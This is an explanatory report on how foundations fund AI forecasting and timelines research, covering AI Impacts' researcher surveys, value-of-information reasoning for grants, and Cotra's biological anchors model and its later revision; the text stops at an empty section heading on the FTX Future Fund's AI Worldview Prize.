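# Philanthropic Funding of Forecasting and AI Trend Research

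## What forecasting and AI trend grants buy, and how information gets a value

Foundations and donor funds support people who estimate how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance and what effects it may have. The funders worry that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Since 2016 they have paid for surveys of researchers, public forecasting websites, panels of experts and databases of AI progress. They also fund work that tries to prevent harm directly, such as technical safety research and policy advocacy, so forecasting competes with that work for money.

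The grants fund two kinds of work. In judgmental forecasting, people, and recently AI systems, use judgment to estimate the probabilities of future events when no statistical model settles the answer. AI trend research measures the inputs and outputs of AI systems (computing power, cost, scores on standard tests) and extrapolates them into the future. Both contribute to AI timelines, which are probability distributions over when AI will reach a stated level of capability.

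### Funders and recipients

Coefficient Giving is the largest of the funders. It was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and this report uses that name for its work before the change. Its money comes chiefly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It ran a Forecasting Fund with its own test of relevance for applicants. It lists that fund as inactive since March 30, 2026, though other parts of the organisation still make forecasting grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which several advisers weigh the applications and a few wealthy donors, mainly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supply the money. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from many people and makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals. The FTX Future Fund started in early 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune and ended that November,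 when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

Four organisations recur among the recipients. AI Impacts is a small research group that studies when and how advanced AI will arrive and is best known for its surveys of AI researchers. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a probability on a public question. It combines the answers and scores them when the outcome is known. Epoch AI collects data on the computing power, cost and performance of AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how to forecast well. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

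### What the money buys

A survey puts the same questions to many people at one time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares surveys with other forecasting methods. They say that language models did most of the drafting and that human researchers directed and checked it. The report cites an AI Impacts survey in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, moved from 2164 to 2116. The two descriptions sound similar, but the median dates are 69 years apart. A survey is therefore good evidence of what researchers believed on a given date, and rather weak evidence of when anything will happen.

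A forecasting platform lets people revise their answers while a question is open and scores them afterwards. It works best for questions that resolve within a few years. Under a $121,124 contract, for example, Hypermind, a prediction-market company, worked with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development. The tournament's questions covered hardware and supercomputing, benchmark performance, research trends and economic impact, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*, a page of an unofficial grants database.

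An expert panel is like a survey that questions the same specialists over a long period, so the organisers can track how opinions change and check the early answers. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years for FRI to set up such a panel to forecast AI capabilities, adoption and economic effects.

Trend data are not a forecast until someone extrapolates from them. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* reproduces the text of a two-year, $4,132,488 Open Philanthropy grant for Epoch to study trends in machine learning and so help others forecast advanced AI and its economic effects. The grant was general support, which Epoch may spend as it sees fit.

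Some grants fund research into which forecasting methods work. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 towards a test of how well language models forecast. Its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes a grant of $10,080,000 over three years, for work that includes studying the difficulties of forecasting human extinction, estimating such risks and looking for early warning signals. Coefficient Giving also paid for projects that promote the use of forecasts in high-stakes decisions, on the view that forecasts serve their purpose only if someone consults them.

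Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals, the continuation of "scaling laws" (the regular improvement of models with more computing power and data) as medium, and specific predicted dates as low. The ratings cover how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurate it is on dates. Nobody can yet measure that accuracy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. AGI would arrive only once, and no forecast of it has resolved on terms that forecasters accept. Forecasters who predict next year's AI test scores well may or may not predict AGI's arrival well.

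### The cross-cutting argument

People who work on AI risk group the ways AI could cause a catastrophe into pathways. In misalignment, a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. In misuse, people use AI for a harmful purpose, such as building a weapon. An accident is an unintended failure in a critical setting. Structural risk comes from pressures between actors, such as a race in which companies or states drop precautions for fear of losing. Hazard-specific work targets one of these pathways, while forecasting is part of what funders call cross-cutting capacity, which is meant to help with all of them.

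The argument begins with the premise that the worst harm on every pathway depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2016. The arrival date of such AI determines how long people have to prepare, and the speed of progress towards it determines how much warning they get. A grant is useful only if its results come in time, so a funder needs some belief about date and speed to compare any two grants, whichever pathways they address. If so, one estimate can serve separate programme officers funding alignment research, defences against engineered pandemics and policy institutes, and it costs the same however many of them read it.

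Holden Karnofsky gave an early version of this reasoning in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which set out Open Philanthropy's case for making AI a priority. He distinguished misuse from accidents (including what others call misalignment) and added a looser category of economic disruption. He observed that rapid and unexpected progress could make all of these worse, because society would have less chance to anticipate and adapt. He also thought that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems might take too few precautions against accidents.

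Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes how the date and speed of AI progress could affect three kinds of risk. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and it calls the piece a rough note. The note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that the most workable safeguards against misalignment use weaker, trusted models to watch and constrain stronger ones, and that these safeguards fail more easily when capabilities jump. On misuse, a longer wait means more years in which AI might help someone engineer a pandemic, but also more years for biological defences to improve. On structural risk, slower progress after automation gives institutions warning before they need solutions.

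The argument does not show that information relevant to a decision would change that decision. Karnofsky himself preferred to fund work that would be useful in many scenarios over work that depended on precise predictions. A funder needs the forecast less as it finds more of that work.

### Decision value

Decision theory has an exact measure for this. The decision value of a piece of research, or its value of information, is the expected gain from choosing after one has seen the result, compared with choosing without it. Write a for an action, θ for the unknown state of the world, u(a, θ) for how well action a turns out in state θ, and s for the signal that the research will deliver. Then:

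V = Eₛ { maxₐ E( u(a, θ) | s ) } − maxₐ E( u(a, θ) )

The first term is the expected value of choosing the best action after seeing the signal and updating on it, averaged over the possible signals. The second term is the expected value of the best action given present beliefs. V is never negative for someone who updates correctly and acts alone, because they can always ignore the signal.

Health economists routinely estimate the value of information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an authority that will adopt a policy to halve air pollution from transport if it expects the policy to avert more than 500 strokes a year. The model gives an expected 375, with a plausible range of about 120 to 800, so on present knowledge the authority does not adopt the policy. If it learned that the true figure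 was 300, its decision would not change and it would gain nothing from the information. If it learned that the true figure was 700, it would adopt the policy and gain 200 averted strokes over the threshold. The value of perfect information is the average of these gains over all possible true figures, weighted by probability. Real studies give imperfect information, so this is the most that any study could be worth, and a study is worth commissioning when its own value exceeds its cost.

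Suppose an AI safety funder is choosing between two portfolios, one designed for short timelines and one for long timelines. The numbers are invented and measure how much good each portfolio does.

| | Timelines are short | Timelines are long |
|---|---|---|
| Short-timelines portfolio | 100 | 40 |
| Long-timelines portfolio | 30 | 90 |

Suppose the funder gives short timelines a 40% chance. The short portfolio then has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64 and the long portfolio 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 90 = 66, so the funder picks the long one. With perfect information, it would always pick the better portfolio for the actual timeline, for an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 90 = 94. Perfect information is therefore worth 94 − 66 = 28.

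A more realistic study gives the right answer 70% of the time, whether timelines are short or long. The probability that it points to short timelines is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. That result raises the funder's probability of short timelines from 40% to 61%, which makes the short portfolio worth 76.5 and the long one 53.5. If the study points to long timelines, the probability falls to 22%, and the long portfolio is worth 76.7 and the short one 53.3. Choosing the better portfolio after each result gives an average value of 76.6, which is 10.6 more than the 66 expected without the study. If a unit of good is worth $1 million to the funder, the funder should pay up to $10.6 million for the study.

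If the same funder starts from a 10% chance of short timelines, the long portfolio is worth 84 and the short one 46. A study result favoring short timelines raises the probability only to 21%, and the short portfolio is better only above about 42%. The funder therefore chooses the long portfolio whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing. Perfect information would still be worth 7, but a study would have to be right more than about 87% of the time to have any value. With these payoffs, a study that is right 70% of the time helps only funders whose starting probability of short timelines is between 23% and 63%.

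### Accuracy, audience and relevance

Research can therefore be accurate and still worthless to a given decision. The 70% study is as accurate in the second case as in the first. Jackson and colleagues use a separate measure for people who want a better estimate when no decision depends on it. This measure is the expected reduction in the variance of the estimate, and somebody has to say what a unit of variance is worth before it can be compared with a cost. Much general-purpose forecasting is probably valued this way, without anyone stating what a unit of variance is worth.

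The calculation also requires knowing how accurate the study is. At a 40% chance of short timelines, a study that is right 55% of the time is worth 1.9, less than a fifth as much as one that is right 70% of the time. Nobody has been able to score long-range forecasts of AGI, so a funder cannot tell which of the two studies it is funding.

The best response to a forecast depends on payoffs as well as probabilities, so people who believe the same forecast can rightly act differently. Forethought estimates that people who can work directly on reducing the risk of an AI takeover have the most leverage if timelines are short, whereas funders have the most if timelines are of medium length, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly.

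A public result can be worth more than a private consultant's report because its value adds up over everyone who uses it. Jackson and colleagues multiply the value per person by the number of people the decision affects, now and later, and warn that this number is uncertain. For a forecast, the equivalent number is how many decision-makers might switch. If ten funders each face the choice above and put the chance of short timelines at 40%, one published study is worth 106 in total. If nine of the ten put it at 10% instead, the study is worth 10.6, even though all ten may read it with interest. Some grantmakers think about their own grants in a similar way. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's page *Our grantmaking process* lists "information value" as one reason for making a grant, since a venture into a new area can inform later decisions by that fund and by others.

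Publishing a forecast can also do harm that the formula leaves out. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts influence what they predict, since expectations of fast progress attract money and talent, which may speed it up. They cite Moore's law, an observation about chips that became the industry's target. A funder worried about AI could therefore benefit from a forecast kept private but be worse off if it were published.

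Suppose a foundation runs three programmes, and each would change its plans if the estimated chance of short AI timelines rose above a threshold. The threshold is 10% for pandemic defence, 42% for alignment research and 80% for policy work. A new study raises the foundation's estimate from 35% to 50%. Under the cross-cutting argument, the study would be credited with value to all three programmes because it is relevant to each, but only alignment research would change its plans.

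People disagree about whether real decisions are close to such switching points. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued that most of what needs doing does not depend on timelines within any reasonable range. He listed better risk assessment, coordination between developers, serious regulation, competent people in government and companies, and basic safety research, but granted that a one-year timeline and a hundred-year timeline call for different actions. He also reported that between 2020 and 2022 he and his colleagues had confidently expected large improvements in text and image generation, and that knowing this had not helped them prepare very much. Early surveys, in his view, had been useful because they made AGI this century a respectable idea, but they had already achieved that.

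Several people who replied to Brundage disagreed. One reported saying "it all depends on AI timelines" about once a week when discussing careers or community building. Another, whose view was closer to Brundage's, cared much more about whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was 1% or 10% than whether it was one third or two thirds. In effect, this person thought that the probability needed to take the problem seriously is low and that most informed people already accept one above it. A third asked about a 50% chance by 2050 versus a 50% chance by 2027, which is a harder case for the sceptics because much long-term work makes sense on the first timeline but not the second. Brundage named the evidence that would change his mind, above all several historical cases in which people had reasonably altered their plans because of timeline work. The critics who claimed in 2026 that forecasting had produced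 no visible gains were in effect saying that such cases were still missing.

### How research could reach a grant

A forecast could alter what a funder does in four ways, and they differ in how much precision they need.

Choosing a cause requires the least precise forecasts. Karnofsky was moderately confident that the chance of "transformative" AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that it was at least 1%. He wrote that if he had thought the chance negligible, AI would still have been a focus area but a lower priority, which at the time mostly meant getting less of the senior staff's time. An estimate of 15% or 25% would presumably have led to the same decision.

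The right size for a budget changes more gradually with a forecast, with no single switching point. One reply to Brundage pointed out that if AGI within ten years is twice as likely, it can be worth spending twice as much for the same result on very expensive projects, such as backing a preferred AI laboratory or developing protective equipment against pandemics. But a small correction to a budget that was already about right brings only a small gain.

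Funders also have to decide whether to spend now or invest and spend later. Long AGI timelines favour patience because they leave time for money to grow and for new researchers to train, but money left unspent when the critical period arrives may do little good. Short timelines also make slow projects less valuable. According to another comment on Brundage's post, a technology that needs 30 years to take effect loses more than half its importance if the median date for AGI is 20 years away.

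A forecast has the most chances to matter in the choice of project. According to Forethought, outreach to school pupils, support for candidates in junior political offices and building a safety research community in China pay off late, whereas detailed plans based on existing techniques are worth most if time is short. A safety researcher who replied to Brundage likewise said they would scale up the best current methods if AGI is five years off, look for new concepts if it is ten, and train people and clarify the problems if it is twenty. The researcher thought the difference between five and ten years mattered a great deal and the difference between 20 and 25 much less. Research on forecasting methods can affect project choice without any view on AI timelines, because Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often attach probabilities to the outcomes of their own grants, of whatever kind, to test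 and refine their judgment.

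## AI Impacts: small grants for surveys and strategic questions

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014 to collect evidence on when human-level AI would arrive and how it would affect the world. The group published most of its early findings on a public reference wiki. The wiki's main subjects, according to *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, are AI timelines, the speed of "takeoff" (the move from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable) and the arguments that AI is dangerous. For one project, the group gathered historical cases of technologies that improved suddenly, such as explosives when nuclear weapons arrived, to help judge whether AI might do the same. AI Impacts has also run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016.

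### Six grants from Open Philanthropy

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | $32,000 | General support |
| June 2018 | $100,000 over two years | General support |
| November 2020 | $50,000 | General support |
| June 2022 | $364,893 | General support |
| August 2023 | $345,000 | Expert survey |
| August 2023 | $620,000 over two years | General support |

The six grants total $1,511,893, and 88% of the money came in June 2022 or later. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts* dates the $620,000 grant to August 2023.

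Open Philanthropy gave very little public reasoning for any of these grants. Its *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) has two sentences, one giving the amount and the other describing AI Impacts' plan to work on "strategic questions related to potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Open Philanthropy repeated the second sentence in 2018 and called the grant "discretionary", its label for smaller grants that staff could approve with a lighter review. In 2020 it repeated the sentence again and named Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra as the investigators. Both were working on Open Philanthropy's own timelines reports, so they were well placed to use AI Impacts' work, but Open Philanthropy did not say whether they had. For the $620,000 grant, almost twenty times the 2016 amount, it wrote only that AI Impacts "works to answer questions about the future of artificial intelligence".

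Staff may have argued the case in more detail in private. A careful estimate of decision value may also not have been worth the staff time for a $32,000 grant, though that reason is weaker for the later grants. None of the published texts names a decision that the work might change, so nobody outside the organisation can check whether it did.

The survey grant is easier to assess because the responses it paid for can be counted. *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, from Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation), records that the amount changed in March 2024. AI Impacts ran surveys in October 2023 and December 2024. The $345,000 comes to about $124 per respondent if it paid only for the 2023 survey, or about $79 if it paid for both.

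### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund prices a charity

AI Impacts also received $162,000 and $179,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the second half of 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. The donors were Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies.

The fund asks its advisers, whom it calls recommenders, to draw a curve for each applicant showing how valuable the next dollar would be at every level of funding. The curve normally starts high and falls to zero at the point where the recommender thinks more money would do no good. Recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves. The donors draw similar curves for the recommenders, and these curves determine how much each donor defers to each recommender. A computer program then simulates handing out the budget in small steps, with each step going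 where the marginal value is highest. The donors decide the final amounts after seeing the results.

Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to divide between a survey group and a policy group (the numbers are invented). She values the first dollar to the survey group at 1.0, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. For the policy group, the value starts at 0.6 and falls in a straight line to zero at $600,000. The survey group gets the first $160,000, because until then its next dollar is worth more than 0.6. The program divides the remaining $140,000 so that the next dollar to either group is worth the same. The survey group ends with $200,000 and the policy group with $100,000, and the next dollar to either would be worth 0.5. If another donor had already given the survey group $100,000, the value of its next dollar would start at 0.75, and the program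 would give about $129,000 of her money to the survey group and $171,000 to the policy group.

This puts forecasting on the same scale as everything else the fund supports, which Open Philanthropy does not do in its published texts. It also makes recommenders think about what a group would do with its last dollar as well as its first. But a recommender's curve is not strictly an estimate of decision value, because she could base it either on who might change plans after reading a survey or on a general impression that the group does good work. The fund has tended to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over applicants that everyone mildly likes. That helps unusual research, and it means a grant may reflect one person's opinion.

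### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts emails people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and asks them when AI will reach various levels and how good or bad the results will be. It invited authors from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from six publication venues in 2023 and 2024.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome |
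|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial news outlet Portfolio. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, implies a date of 2060 for the 2022 survey, but the difference is too small to matter.

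High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three points on a probability curve for its arrival, for example the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fit a curve to each person's points, average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Individual curves vary widely, so few respondents would give the combined date as their own.

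The date moved 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the largest shift in the series. AI Impacts widened its sample in 2023, which may explain part of the shift, but OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between the two surveys. The 2024 survey used the same venues as the 2023 survey, and the date moved another five years.

The falling response rate makes each survey harder to interpret than the one before. In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The nine tenths who didn't respond could hold quite different views. Sarma and colleagues note that such samples may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the forecast dates too early. Portfolio reports that the survey team is also concerned about underrepresenting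 the people who build the most capable systems, which is probably happening because frontier companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws from. This would probably make the dates too late, but nobody knows the size of either bias.

A funder who looked only at the rise in the median risk from 5% to 10% would also overestimate how much more worried researchers had become. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of a debate audience at Harvard, quotes the 2023 question, which asks about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In 2024 the mean was 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

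In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research, but they were split almost evenly on the best pace of AI development over the next five years, with 34% favoring a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one.

The surveys also cover particular dangers, which could in principle help a funder divide money among them. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. Roughly 70% said the same of dangerous groups gaining access to powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. But the question measures concern about each scenario, not how much good another dollar would do there, and funders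 who worry mainly about misalignment have their own reasons to rank the list differently.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts randomly asks its survey respondents either when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, a question about tasks, or when every occupation will be fully automatable. In 2024, respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching the tasks milestone by 2042 and the occupations milestone by 2098. The difference in wording therefore changed the forecast by 56 years, compared with a 19-year change in the tasks forecast over eight years of AI progress from 2016 to 2024.

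The question asks whether machines *could* do the work, so the time employers take to install them should not make the occupations date later. The order of the two dates therefore makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Each person answered only one version, so the contradiction is between the two groups' answers. TheZvi, a blogger who writes regularly about AI, called the 2023 results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions" in *AI Impacts Survey*.

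According to the survey paper, the reason for such a large gap is unknown. The order of the questions could explain part of it. People in the occupations group first consider particular jobs, including one they expect to be among the last automated, so they have a hard case in mind when they reach the general question. Many researchers also probably have no settled view of the date and form one when asked. If so, averaging the two versions would not give a better estimate, because the result would depend on how many people saw each wording.

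The gap between the two wordings matters for some decisions and hardly at all for others. In the 2023 survey, the chance of machines doing every task reached 10% in 2027, and the chance of their doing every occupation reached 10% in 2037. Both dates are within 20 years of the survey, so a funder who uses Karnofsky's test, a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, would make AI a priority on either wording if these milestones are treated as a stand-in for transformative AI.

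Suppose a funder in 2026 is considering a programme for school pupils who would begin useful safety research around 2046. Going by the 2024 tasks date, machines will more likely than not be able to do that research before the pupils can, but going by the occupations date, the pupils will probably have decades of useful work ahead of them. The survey cannot help the funder until they choose a wording, and it gives no reason to prefer either. The same problem affects any choice between projects that would produce results in the 2040s and projects that would do so sooner.

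### The cost of late results

AI Impacts collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, 21 months later. In July 2025 the user AlexChalk posted *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking for newer surveys because the ones he knew were getting old. Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. That October AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described them as "coming soon".

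Other researchers used the 2023 figures in the meantime. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the survey's extinction question. Their median answer was 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The paper compares this with the 5% median of the 1,321 researchers who answered in 2023, which makes the models' estimate look twice as high as the experts'. The 2024 researchers had the same median as the models. The Harvard study also used the 2023 figures, and suggested the gap of more than two years as one reason its audience's median answer, between 40% and 60%, was so much higher.

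The delay probably mattered less to a funder choosing grants. Anyone who took the tasks date at face value kept using 2047 when 2042 was the better figure, and that could matter for a project due to mature in 2045. But a funder who had noticed the 56-year gap between wordings would not have based such a choice on a five-year correction. A funder could also avoid the delay by asking the researchers for early results, though other readers would still have to wait. The bigger problem is that the answers were already out of date when they were published. The 50% date had moved by 12 years and then by five between surveys about fourteen months apart, and 21 months is long enough for another shift of that size.

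### Who used the surveys

The press has made the most use of the surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts. In January 2024 many headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, a result that Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered critically. A few months later, Pillay's TIME profile *Katja Grace* (2024) credited her with giving the public some sense of what AI researchers expect. When the 2024 results appeared, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, sensibly used them as a broader sample to check interviews with an unrepresentative group of current and former AI company staff. Portfolio adds a caution from a separate study of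 more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. The two findings can both hold, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

Evidence that a government changed a policy because of the surveys is much harder to find. Karnofsky, a senior grantmaker, listed the 2016 survey in a 2021 essay as one of several grounds for his view of timelines, though he already held that view. He also noted that slightly different questions had produced much later estimates.

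Longterm Wiki does list one grant whose stated purpose names an earlier survey: $250,000 to AI Impacts in June 2022 to support "rerunning the highly-cited survey" of 2016. The grant is not among Open Philanthropy's six and appears to have come from the FTX Future Fund. The implied reason for repeating the survey is that many people cited it, which shows that it had an audience but not that it changed anyone's decisions. Open Philanthropy paid for a survey in 2023 without saying what it had learned from the earlier ones.

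### AI Impacts today

The two-year, $620,000 grant of 2023 is the latest in Open Philanthropy's list of grants to AI Impacts, and would have ended around August 2025. AI Impacts published at least eleven blog posts in 2024 and one in 2025, the survey FAQ. At least six more posts and the fourth survey followed in 2026. AI Impacts now describes itself as "a research project", led by Grace, that works on "decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence". It gives no staff numbers. Most of its work from before 2023 is on the wiki.

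## Funders' own AI timelines research and prize contests

AI Impacts relies on others to act on its surveys. Open Philanthropy also did its own timelines research, and two funders offered prizes to anyone who could change their minds about AI. The people who received these forecasts also controlled the money, so any effect on grants should be easier to trace.

### Karnofsky's 20-year estimate

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained why he saw a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, an estimate that helped make AI a priority for Open Philanthropy. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser had reviewed the evidence on timelines for the organisation's investigation of AI risk. The best survey available, from 2014, implied a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). Karnofsky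 gave it little weight because he thought respondents had answered off the cuff, and he found few useful trends to extrapolate.

He relied more on long conversations with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were his friends and early in their careers, and he warned that they were not a representative sample. He did not expect to convince sceptical readers, since so much of his evidence came from undocumented conversations.

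Karnofsky used the estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years to judge whether early work could help and how important the cause was. He chose 20 years because philanthropy often takes decades to build up a field, so a foundation should treat a technology that might arrive that soon as urgent. He had also believed that safety research done in 2016 would be irrelevant by the time transformative AI arrived, and a real chance that it would arrive within 20 years weakened that objection. He thought the stakes were so much higher than in Open Philanthropy's work on US policy that AI was more important even after a discount for the 10% chance.

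This is the clearest public example of a timelines estimate affecting a funding allocation, because Karnofsky also wrote what he would have done without the estimate. However, a rough figure was enough for that decision.

### How the biological anchors model works

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, for a more detailed estimate. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Biological Anchors* gave the length of her draft report as 169 pages and predicted that the report would affect millions of dollars in funding. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

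For each future year, Cotra's model compares the computation needed to train a transformative system with the computation a developer could afford. Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Nobody knows how many FLOP the training would take, so Cotra made six guesses based on biology, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | Basis for the guess | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Time for better methods to halve the need |
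|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation while it learns | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting seconds | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network trained on tasks of intermediate length | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting years | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
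| Evolution | All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

Each figure in the third column is the middle of a wide distribution. Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. The probability that developers can afford transformative AI by year t is then:

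P(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Pr( Rᵢ / kᵢ(t) ≤ S(t) / p(t) )

Here wᵢ is the weight on anchor i, and Rᵢ is the number of FLOP it requires with 2020 methods. kᵢ(t) is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced that requirement by year t. S(t) is the amount a developer will spend on one training run, and p(t) is the price of a FLOP. The chance rises over time because spending grows, computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

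A simplified calculation shows how much the forecast depends on the growth rate. GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor required about 300 billion times as much. If algorithms, prices and spending together multiply effective computation by 3.6 every year, developers reach that amount in about 21 years, around 2041. If the multiple is 10.7, they reach it in about 11 years, around 2031. Cotra's full model gave later dates than the first calculation because she also put weight on more demanding anchors and expected spending to grow more slowly as it approached what the world economy could support.

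The model gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called the method the best available for a "best guess estimate" of the date. He also argued that it was better for bounding timelines than for pinpointing them.

Karnofsky's 2016 test for whether Open Philanthropy should work on AI required a 10% chance within 20 years. The report estimated a 10% chance within 11 years, so by that test it did not change the decision. If the report was useful for any decisions, it was for those that depend more on exact dates, such as how fast to spend and which projects to fund.

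### The 2022 revision and the error in the model

In 2020 Cotra estimated a 15% probability by 2036 and a median of 2050. In 2022 she revised this to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. One reader was surprised that the new probabilities rose by almost 4 points a year in the late 2030s but only 1 point a year in the 2040s. Cotra had called the numbers rough and volatile, so a funder should not have relied on the exact shape of the curve, but the increase for 2036, from 15% to 35%, was still large.

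The 2052 median now looks far too late to most people who study the question. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 put the gain at about 200%. Her forecasts of spending growth and falling computing costs were close.

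Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of how much computation later systems needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That amount fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise directly for something nobody had built yet. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

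The correction moves the date by a decade or more. In 2023 Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a version that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. Keeping only the most plausible anchor hardly changes the result, so the choice of anchors mattered much less than the growth rates. Open Philanthropy would therefore probably have benefited more from another month of research on algorithms than from another month on brains and evolution.

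Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI catastrophe, rejected the method in 2021. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected that if the current approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would invent a better one first. His conclusion that the dates were too late has held up better than his expectation of a new approach, since progress has come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms.

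Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, recalls replacing the inputs to Cotra's model with his own and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if one model can produce 2030 or 2050, the user is probably choosing the inputs by intuition. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuition. If so, Cotra's report was useful to someone who disagreed with its headline date, because it showed him which inputs to argue about.

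Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project now estimates the required computation from measurements by METR, a group that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, whereas Cotra estimated it from biology. The project's forecast timeline shortened slightly in 2026.

### The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize

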